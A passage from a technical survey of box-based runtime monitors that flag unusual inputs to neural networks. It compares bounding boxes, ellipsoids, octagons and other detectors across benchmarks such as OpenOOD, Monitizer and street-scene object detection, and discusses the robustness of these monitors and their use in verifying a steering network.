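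The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the subject was medical entrance exams. Normal inputs were paraphrases of medical questions. Unusual inputs were 100 questions from each of five other subjects: three close to medicine (anatomy, biology and nutrition) and two far from it (law and computer science).

Wu and colleagues also trained a second version of the model to reduce an additional loss, the Euclidean distance between the *Av* vectors of a question and a paraphrase of it written by another language model. They wanted to keep paraphrases close to the original questions so that the boxes would need less enlargement.

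The table compares the boxes with two other detectors by the share of questions each one rejected. Lower is better in the first column, and higher is better in the others. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the mean of the training vectors, taking correlations into account. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a vector with that of the mean.

| Detector | Paraphrases | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
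|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the added loss** | | | | | | |
| Boxes, Δ = 0.2 | 64% | 84% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Boxes, Δ = 0.4 | 45% | 70% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| Boxes, Δ = 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 53% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| Boxes, Δ = 1 | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6% | 24% | 52% | 35% | 81% | 97% |
| Cosine similarity | 5% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 67% | 96% |
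| **With the added loss** | | | | | | |
| Boxes, Δ = 0.2 | 77% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Boxes, Δ = 1 | 40% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Boxes, Δ set for 95% acceptance | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7% | 25% | 49% | 35% | 96% | 77% |
| Cosine similarity | 9% | 17% | 41% | 26% | 97% | 81% |

Without the added loss, enlarging the boxes reduces one error but increases the other. Raising Δ from 0.2 to 1 cuts the share of paraphrases rejected from 64% to 9%, but the share of anatomy questions rejected also falls, from 84% to 22%. At Δ = 1, the boxes are no better than the Mahalanobis distance. They reject more paraphrases and fewer unusual questions in every subject except nutrition.

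Δ is set so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal questions in a separate calibration set. With the added loss, the boxes then reject 55% of anatomy questions and 91% of nutrition questions, compared with 25% and 35% for the Mahalanobis distance. They also reject fewer paraphrases. The gain seems to come from combining boxes with training, since the same loss hardly changed the Mahalanobis results for these two subjects.

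At Δ = 1, the boxes reject 9% of paraphrases in the model trained without the loss and 40% in the model trained with it. The loss may shrink the clusters as a whole, so that one standard deviation becomes a smaller distance. A builder therefore cannot reuse a value of Δ from one network in another.

With 100 questions per subject, a rejection rate of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The advantages in anatomy and nutrition are well beyond chance, but those in biology (58% against 49%) and computer science (84% against 77%) may not be. Wu and colleagues list as limitations their use of one small model, little training data and few random seeds. The weight of the added loss mattered little, as the boxes outperformed both other detectors at six settings between 0.1 and 10.

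### Scores instead of yes or no

Yahiaoui and colleagues define two anomaly scores. The exceedance count is the number of violated bounds, and they use it to compare layers and clusters on CIFAR. The exceedance distance is the same sum that *BAM* uses to sort vectors outside the boxes. If the predicted class has several boxes, the score is the lowest value among them.

The two scores can disagree. Take a box that runs from 0 to 1 in each of four coordinates:

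| Vector | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.3 |
| (2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.0 |

The first vector is more unusual by the count, because it violates three bounds, but the second is more unusual by the distance, because its single violation is large. The distance also depends on the scale of the neurons. If the first neuron's values and bounds were ten times smaller, the second vector's distance would be only 0.1, which is less than the 0.21 the first vector would have. The count would stay the same, since it doesn't depend on the size of a violation.

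Both scores depend on the predicted class, which is a problem when the network is undecided. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also average the score over all classes, weighting each by its softmax probability. Suppose the network gives class A a probability of 0.6 and class B 0.4, and the vector has a count of 0 for A and 50 for B. The score for the predicted class alone is 0, but the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20. The average is higher for inputs that leave the network uncertain and do not fit all the likely classes. Computing the average requires checking the boxes of every class, which is about 1,000 times as many boxes when there are 1,000 classes.

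Inside a box, both the count and the distance are zero, so neither can rank the vectors there. This also limits how strict the monitor can become. With a box around 5,000 vectors with 40 independent coordinates, 98.4% of normal inputs score zero. Any threshold either accepts all of these inputs or rejects every input. To accept only 95% of normal inputs, the builder would have to trim the box or choose at random among the inputs that score zero.

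Other scores do vary inside a box. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) takes a vector's distance from the cluster's mean in each coordinate, divides it by the box's radius (half its side) in that coordinate, and uses the largest result. This is nearly the ratio Henzinger and colleagues use to calculate γ, but measured from the mean instead of the midpoint. The difference matters for skewed clusters. If four vectors have the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 in some coordinate, the mean is 1 and the radius is 2, so the last vector has a distance of 1.5. At the default threshold of 1, the monitor would reject a vector it was built from.

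Such a score still does not reliably distinguish the empty parts of a box from the occupied ones. Suppose the training vectors lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with their mean at (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.9, 0.1) is in an empty corner and has a distance of 0.8 from the mean. A training vector at (0.95, 0.95) has a distance of 0.9, so it is scored as more unusual than the point in the empty corner.

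No formula based only on the bounds and the mean can do better. If the training vectors lay along the falling diagonal instead, they would produce the same square and the same mean, but (0.9, 0.1) would be among them. The formula would therefore give this point the same score whether it is ordinary or unusual. Averaging over classes adds information about the other classes, but not about where the vectors lie within this box. To separate the two cases, the builder needs more boxes or a description that records how the neurons vary together.

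### Boxes that tolerate small input changes

The rules so far enlarge a box according to the activation vectors. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, starts instead from changes to the input that the monitor should ignore. Cheng developed this method after testing monitors on a laboratory race track, where small differences in lighting caused false alarms. Enlarging the monitor with additional validation data did not remove enough of them.

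Cheng replaces each training vector with an interval for every neuron. The interval covers all values the neuron can take if each number in the input changes by at most ε. Cheng computes these intervals with interval bound propagation, the technique used in safety proofs. For each neuron, the box runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end across all training inputs.

In the two-class example, the first watched neuron has weights −0.2 and 0.8, so changing each input by up to 0.05 can move its value by at most (0.2 + 0.8) × 0.05 = 0.05. The second neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.6, so its value can move by at most 0.045. The box for class A therefore grows from [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] to [0.25, 0.57] × [0.405, 0.555]. The input (0.54, 0.46) is close to the training input (0.5, 0.5), but its vector (0.26, 0.438) is outside the original box and inside the enlarged one.

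Cheng proves that if the monitor raises a warning, no training input lies within ε of the new input in every coordinate. A tight box guarantees this only for ε = 0. The proof holds for any distribution and number of vectors, but it covers only inputs close to a training input. If the monitor has separate boxes for each class, the network must also predict the same class for the new input and the training input.

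Propagated intervals can be loose, but Cheng also allows the change to begin at a later layer, which makes the box tighter. The guarantee then covers inputs with similar values at that layer instead of inputs with similar pixels. Adding training vectors does not reduce the enlargement, which depends on the network's weights and on ε.

On the race track, the robust construction reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no figures. Some other monitors in the test had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning, so a low false alarm rate alone was not a sign of success.

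### Updating the boxes with human labels

A builder can also correct the boundary while the system runs. In the framework of Kueffner and colleagues, a person labels every input that the monitor rejects. If the network's prediction was wrong, the label becomes training data, and the network and the monitor learn a new class once enough examples of it have accumulated. If the prediction was right, the rejection was a false alarm.

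The monitor responds to false alarms only when its precision, the share of justified warnings, falls below a chosen level such as 90%. It then recalculates the cluster means and raises the threshold for the class from *t* to

*t* + (*D* − *t*) · *s*\*/*s*,

where *D* is the distance of the wrongly rejected vector, *s* is the number of examples collected for the class, and *s*\* is a fixed number, by default 5% of the average class size. For MNIST, *s*\* is about 300. If the threshold is 1, the vector's distance is 1.3 and *s* is 600, the new threshold is 1.15. The more examples there are, the less a single outlier can move the boundary. If *s* were smaller than *s*\*, however, the formula would raise the threshold beyond the rejected vector.

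These updates can only raise the threshold *t*, because a vector is rejected only if *D* is greater than *t*. The person never sees the inputs that the monitor accepts, so misses do not tighten the boundary the way false alarms loosen it. Having people also label a random sample of accepted inputs would reveal some of the misses.

Kueffner and colleagues tested the framework on five image collections, starting with a network trained on about half of the classes. They limited labels to 5% of the dataset, or 10% for a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The adjustable monitor had higher precision than ordinary boxes in the same framework on four of the five collections, including MNIST (81% against 60%), and slightly lower precision on traffic signs (67% against 70%). It also used a different distance and transformed the activations, so the threshold updates explain only part of the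 difference. In a separate MNIST test, precision was lower when the threshold stayed fixed.

They also retrained the network to make the clusters more compact, much as *LoRA-BAM* did later. The added loss is the monitor's own distance, and its weight falls automatically if the network's accuracy drops. On traffic signs, precision stayed at 67%, but the system learned 42 of the 43 classes instead of 37. In tests without human labels, retraining mostly increased the share of unknown inputs that the monitor detected. On some datasets it also caused more false alarms, because tighter clusters have smaller boxes, which exclude normal inputs that the retraining did not pull inward.

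## Comparing boxes with other shapes and detectors

A box takes little memory to store and little computation to check, but it doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Other shapes capture some of this and so exclude some of the box's empty regions, but they usually need more memory and computing time. In the available tests, boxes perform about as well as detectors that use similar features but need more resources, though the ranking changes with the network, the type of unusual input and the tuning.

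### What each shape encloses

The table compares the methods using the five two-dimensional vectors from earlier, with (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) on the right and (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) on the left. It shows how each method classifies two new points. The point (0.9, 0.9) is in the empty upper right corner of the box, and (0.5, 0.5) is in the gap between the two groups. The storage column shows how many numbers each method stores for *d* neurons and *n* training vectors.

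| Method | Storage | Steps per check | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 2*d* | about *d* | accept | accept |
| Ball | *d* + 1 | about *d* | accept | accept |
| Octagon | 2*d*² | about *d*² | reject | accept |
| Ellipsoid | about *d*²/2 | about *d*² | reject | accept |
| On/off patterns | up to *dn* bits | about *d* | accept | accept |
| Nearest neighbour | *dn* | about *dn* | reject | accept |
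| Two boxes | 4*d* | about *d* | reject | reject |

A ball has no corners, but it must be equally wide in every direction. The smallest disc around the five vectors contains both new points and has an area of 1.02, compared with 0.72 for the box.

An octagon is a box with extra bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of coordinates. In the example, the sum runs from 0.6 to 1.3, so the octagon excludes the point (0.9, 0.9), whose sum is 1.8. The area falls to 0.425. An octagon always lies between the box and the convex hull. With 40 neurons, it has 3,200 bounds instead of 80, but each bound still involves at most two neurons. If the data fill a ball of radius 1 in 40 dimensions, the point with every coordinate at 0.7 satisfies all 3,200 bounds, although it is 4.4 radii from the centre.

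Ellipsoids come from the Mahalanobis distance. For a vector *v*, a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

√((*v* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)).

The points within a given distance form an ellipsoid, which can tilt to follow correlations between neurons. The five vectors are between 0.8 and 1.8 from their mean on this scale, while (0.9, 0.9) is at 3.5. But (0.5, 0.5) is at 0.3, so the gap between the groups counts as the most typical region.

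The builder also has to choose how large to make the ellipsoid. If the vectors are normally distributed in 40 dimensions, 95% of them lie within a distance of 7.5. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan advise against simply assuming a normal distribution and suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Its multidimensional version guarantees that 95% of the vectors are included only at a distance of 28, which makes the ellipsoid far looser.

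Estimating the covariance matrix can be harder still. With 500 vectors and 512 neurons, the matrix for a single class has no inverse. The usual Mahalanobis detector therefore gives each class its own mean but uses one matrix for all classes. Even then, the result can be unstable. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tested such a detector in *Monitizer*, their software tool for tuning and comparing 19 monitors, on an MNIST network with CIFAR-10 photographs as unusual inputs. Its AUROC was 100% on a GPU and 46% on a CPU. The values from the two processors differed by at most about a millionth, but this changed the estimated matrix drastically. Rounding differences that small would move a box's bounds by at most about a millionth.

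On/off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron is active, so each one covers an unlimited region. In the example, both neurons are active in all five vectors, so the pattern monitor accepts any point with two positive coordinates. It rejects only combinations of active neurons that never occurred in training. A decision diagram makes each check fast but can become too large to build. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of 8 GB of memory with 84 neurons. With 40 neurons, the patterns took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check, while boxes on four layers took 8 seconds and 2 seconds. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, a later method skips the diagram, stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

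A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the training vectors and scores a new vector by its distance to the closest ones. It can follow any shape, and the region it accepts fits the data more closely as vectors are added. In the example, the threshold must be at least 0.42 to accept each of the five vectors by its distance to another. That threshold also accepts (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.32 from its nearest neighbour. Five vectors are too few to show whether the gap is real.

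Storing every vector from the 512-neuron penultimate layer on CIFAR-100 takes 25.6 million numbers. The square-root rule gives 22 boxes per class, which take 2.3 million. The Mahalanobis detector needs about 180,000, and a single box per class needs about 100,000.

Only the two boxes reject both points. A union of boxes can leave out the gap between two groups, which no single convex shape can do. But a builder could also fit one ball, octagon or ellipsoid to each cluster.

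### The 2019 comparison on MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues compared balls, octagons and boxes on the second-to-last layer of their MNIST network. They judged balls too coarse to be effective, because the neurons' ranges differ. They expected octagons to detect more unknown digits than boxes but also to raise more false alarms.

An octagon lies inside the box around the same vectors, so it rejects everything the box rejects. It has 2*d*² bounds, each of which makes at most one vector critical, so the counting argument that limits the box's false alarm rate to 2*d*/(*n* + 1) gives a limit of 2*d*²/(*n* + 1) for the octagon. With 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, the limit rises from 1.3% to 53%. Actual rates may be lower, but the higher limit shows that octagons can need far more data.

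Boxes on four layers detected more unknown digits than the octagons did, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. These boxes have 566 bounds, two for each of 283 neurons, and the corresponding limit on false alarms is about 9%.

This comparison changed the layers as well as the shape. The boxes used information from three layers that the octagons did not cover, so the result does not show that boxes describe a given layer better. It does support using computing time on this network for more layers rather than for more bounds on one layer. Octagons on all four layers would have separated the two effects, but with 283 neurons they would have had about 160,000 bounds. The experiment also dates from 2019 and used only small images of digits, so it provides little evidence about current networks.

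### Boxes as the premise of a proof

Boxes can be used to prove properties of a network as well as to detect unusual inputs. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this for a network developed by Audi, which reads camera images and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. A typical property is that the network's output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

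Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over millions of pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to recognise this condition from the activation vector of a layer near the output. The proof then has to show that no vector *v* in a set *S* satisfies both of these conditions:

- The small network classifies *v* as "bends to the right".
- The remaining layers of the main network turn *v* into a dangerous output.

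If *S* contains every vector that any combination of pixel values could produce, the proof covers all inputs. But the search then finds counterexamples such as images without texture, which experts dismiss because no camera on a road would record them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead let *S* be the box around the vectors from the training data. The proof then applies only while the vector stays in this box, which a monitor checks as the car drives.

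A loose box can make such a proof fail. Suppose the builder of the two-class network from the worked example wants to prove that every vector in the box for class A is classified as A. The output for A minus the output for B is *v₁* − 0.6*v₂*, which is positive for all four training vectors. The proof fails because this difference is −0.006 at the box's corner (0.30, 0.51).

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that boxes can lead to a "huge over-approximation" and sometimes added bounds on the difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer. In the small example, *v₂* − *v₁* is at most 0.15 for the training vectors but 0.21 at the corner. With this bound added, the smallest value of *v₁* − 0.6*v₂* is 0.03, and the proof succeeds. The input (0.63, 0.534) produces a vector close to the corner, but the monitor now rejects it because *v₂* − *v₁* is 0.208, above the limit of 0.15. In the Audi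 network, a counterexample in an empty corner might be a vector that no road image can produce.

With these additional bounds, 40 neurons need 158 bounds in total, while an octagon needs 3,200. But the additional bounds cover only neighbouring neurons, whose order in a fully connected layer is usually arbitrary, and they leave out sums. They would not exclude (0.9, 0.9) in the example with five vectors, because a high value in one neuron goes with a low value in the other. All these bounds are linear, which suits the mixed-integer linear programming that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used for the proof. Balls and ellipsoids would add quadratic conditions.

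They proved that the steering network never outputs a direction far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never outputs "straight" in that case, and they suspected that the network was at fault rather than the box. The guarantee also depends on the small network that detects the bend. If the small network misses a right-hand bend with probability γ, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small network did barely better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information that the steering decision does not need.

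### BAM against VOS

For object detection, Wu and colleagues compared *BAM* with VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), a detector that requires changing the network and retraining it. VOS models each class with a single normal distribution, so its accepted region is convex and has one centre. *BAM* uses many boxes per class and attaches to a network that is already trained.

The table shows the FPR95 in per cent for two street-scene datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and three versions of the network. Each cell gives the result for *BAM* first and VOS second. Each column covers one source of unusual objects.

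| Normal data and network | MS-COCO | OpenImages | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | 3.7 / 16.0 | 1.6 / 7.5 | 5.2 / 19.0 |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | 4.2 / 6.1 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 9.0 / 14.5 |
| KITTI, RegNetX | 7.5 / 12.5 | 5.1 / 5.5 | 9.9 / 14.9 |
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | 37.8 / 48.9 | 31.3 / 41.9 | 47.6 / 53.6 |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | 23.4 / 37.3 | 8.5 / 21.3 | 32.5 / 45.7 |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | 38.9 / 42.9 | 26.7 / 34.2 | 47.7 / 46.8 |

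*BAM* has the lower rate in 16 of 18 comparisons and leads by more than ten points in seven of them. VOS leads by less than one point in the other two. On KITTI, *BAM* added 0.3 milliseconds to a detection time of 40.8 milliseconds.

Wu and colleagues attribute *BAM*'s clear advantage over VOS to the union of boxes, which can surround several separate groups. But the cause is uncertain because the two methods also differ in how the network was trained and in how they describe each group. A test with one box per class, or with several normal distributions per class, would show which difference matters. *BAM*'s miss rate also depends on the dataset. With ResNet-50, it misses 4% of the MS-COCO objects when the normal data are from KITTI and 38% when they are from BDD100K.

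### The OpenOOD results

Yahiaoui and colleagues made the broadest comparison. In March 2026 they tested their box scores on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and trained networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first for far unusual inputs and then for near ones. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes of photographs, and ImageNet-200 has 200 of those classes. RMDS is an improved version of the Mahalanobis detector. SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing a score from its outputs.

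| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.7 / 88.0 | 77.8 / 80.3 | 90.1 / 83.3 | 85.2 / 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 / 84.2 | 69.4 / 58.7 | 74.7 / 61.9 | 74.3 / 55.4 |
| RMDS | 92.2 / 89.8 | 82.9 / 80.2 | 88.1 / 82.6 | 86.4 / 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 / 90.6 | 82.4 / 80.2 | 93.2 / 81.6 | 90.2 / 71.1 |
| SCALE | 86.4 / 84.8 | 81.4 / 81.0 | 94.0 / 84.8 | 96.5 / 81.4 |
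| Boxes, predicted class | 94.5 / 90.7 | 88.0 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 79.9 | 91.8 / 75.5 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 94.5 / 90.7 | 88.7 / 80.0 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 95.1 / 78.6 |

Both box rows count the violated bounds, and the last one averages the counts, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For far inputs, this averaged score beats every other detector in the table on three of the four datasets; on ImageNet-1K, it is behind SCALE. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 88.7%, compared with 82.9% for RMDS, the best of the other distance-based methods.

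Near inputs are harder to detect than far ones. On CIFAR-100, the averaged box score is no better than the plain softmax probability, and on both ImageNet datasets SCALE does better. A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many inputs. On CIFAR-100, the averaged score has an FPR95 of 42% for far inputs and 58% for near ones.

The lead on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the summaries of convolutional layers. In the earlier comparison of layers, boxes around the penultimate layer alone scored 83.5% for far inputs, close to nearest neighbours and RMDS, which typically use that layer too. Averaging over classes adds only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, boxes around the penultimate layer score 92.5%, slightly below nearest neighbours. So on similar features, the boxes roughly match nearest neighbours, which stores about ten times as many numbers.

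On ImageNet-200, the boxes outperform nearest neighbours for far inputs only when they use the softmax probabilities. Without these, the boxes score 91.5% against 93.2% for nearest neighbours. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not give the other distance-based detectors the same layer summaries or averaging, so the table compares complete methods rather than shapes alone.

The results for transformers are better evidence for the boxes themselves, because they don't rely on convolutional summaries. Yahiaoui and colleagues used the output of a single block in two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For near inputs, the score for the predicted class alone reached 82.0% on ViT-B/16 and 81.3% on Swin-T, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing methods. Averaging raised the box scores to 82.3% and 83.0%. For far inputs, the boxes were within one point of the best method on both networks.

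SCALE had no published results for these transformers. ASH, an earlier method that SCALE builds on, scored 95.7% for far inputs on ResNet-50 but 51.6% on ViT-B/16 and 44.6% on Swin-T. A builder therefore cannot assume that a detector will rank the same on different types of network.

### Tests by researchers who did not design a box monitor

The comparisons so far come from people who had designed a box monitor, and others have reached very different conclusions. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than chance. When the unusual inputs belonged to new classes, the box monitor missed only 9–16% of them but rejected 61–79% of normal images.

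In this benchmark, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues projected the activation vectors to two dimensions before building the boxes, whereas the original monitor of Henzinger and colleagues bounds every neuron. With five clusters and about 4,000 vectors per class, two-dimensional boxes should have a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.5%, although this general limit is only a rough guide when the clusters come from the same data as the boxes. The reported rate on CIFAR-10 was 72%. The gap suggests that the vectors of new images differ greatly from those of training images, or that there is a problem with the projection. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against full-dimensional boxes.

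Azeem and colleagues tested the original method in *Monitizer*, with equally poor results. They used random search to tune four monitors on an MNIST network, aiming to reject as many CIFAR-10 photographs as possible while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. The Gaussian monitor sets each neuron's interval from its mean and standard deviation and tolerates some violations. The energy score and ODIN use the network's outputs. The table shows the share of images each monitor rejected.

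| Images | Boxes | Gaussian | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal digits | 9% | 29% | 3% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% | 17% | 2% |
| Textures | 0% | 99% | 23% | 1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1% | 91% | 51% | 14% |
| Japanese characters | 1% | 91% | 31% | 15% |
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 9% | 29% | 8% | 19% |

The box monitor rejected normal digits more often than photographs. This is a serious failure, but it may say more about the tuning than about boxes. The search could have made the monitor much stricter, since it was allowed to reject 30% of normal digits and rejected only 9%. Wu and colleagues had likewise found that coarse clusters miss many clothing pictures and that smaller ones help. The Gaussian monitor used almost its entire allowance, so the two columns are not comparable at equal false alarms. It also has one interval per neuron, just like a box,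 so its success cannot be due to a better shape. (Two of the researchers behind *Monitizer* had helped to design it.)

When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters, the box monitor did better than the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except inverted ones. On CIFAR-10, the box monitor ran out of memory on machines with 190 GB. Henzinger and colleagues ran their box monitor on a laptop with 8 GB, so the implementation is a more likely cause of the memory failure than the boxes themselves.

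Some of the tool's other figures may also be unreliable. *Monitizer* reports an AUROC of 6% for the Gaussian monitor on CIFAR-10 photographs, although the tuned version rejected 99% of them. An AUROC so far below 50% may mean that the evaluation reversed the direction of the score.

The results of these tests also depend on which unusual inputs the designers choose. In *Monitizer*, a detector called GradNorm had the highest AUROC for digits with Gaussian noise, at 89%, but scored 0% for inverted digits. Someone who tested only on noise would have chosen GradNorm. No collection of test images can represent everything a camera may encounter, and an average over several collections depends on how many of each kind are included.

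The most favourable independent result comes from *SENA* (2023), by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues. Three of the team had also worked on the 2021 benchmark. They compared the box monitor with a new monitor, SENA, which stores a tenth of the training vectors and measures the average distance to them. They ranked five monitors in 38 experiments by a correlation coefficient that is 1 if every decision is right and 0 for chance. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

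| Type of unusual input | Experiments | Boxes | SENA | Energy | Largest output | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Distorted images | 16 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Boxes came first or close to first in every group, in a test whose designers had reason to favour a competitor. Part of the advantage comes from the rule against tuning monitors on test data. The three output-based methods had to take their thresholds from the training images, on which a well-trained network makes few mistakes, whereas a box monitor already has a boundary. AUROC does not reflect this advantage because it does not depend on a threshold, but it would help someone who has to install a monitor without examples of unusual inputs.

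SENA's designers also defined success differently from OpenOOD. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) distinguishes detecting inputs from outside the training distribution from detecting wrong predictions. If a network correctly classifies a blurred photograph of a dog and the monitor rejects it, the rejection is a success by the first definition but a false alarm by the second. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues used the second definition. Although the box monitor ranked first on distorted images, it raised many false alarms on them. It would suit a system that can stop whenever conditions become unfamiliar better than one that has to keep working in fog or poor light.
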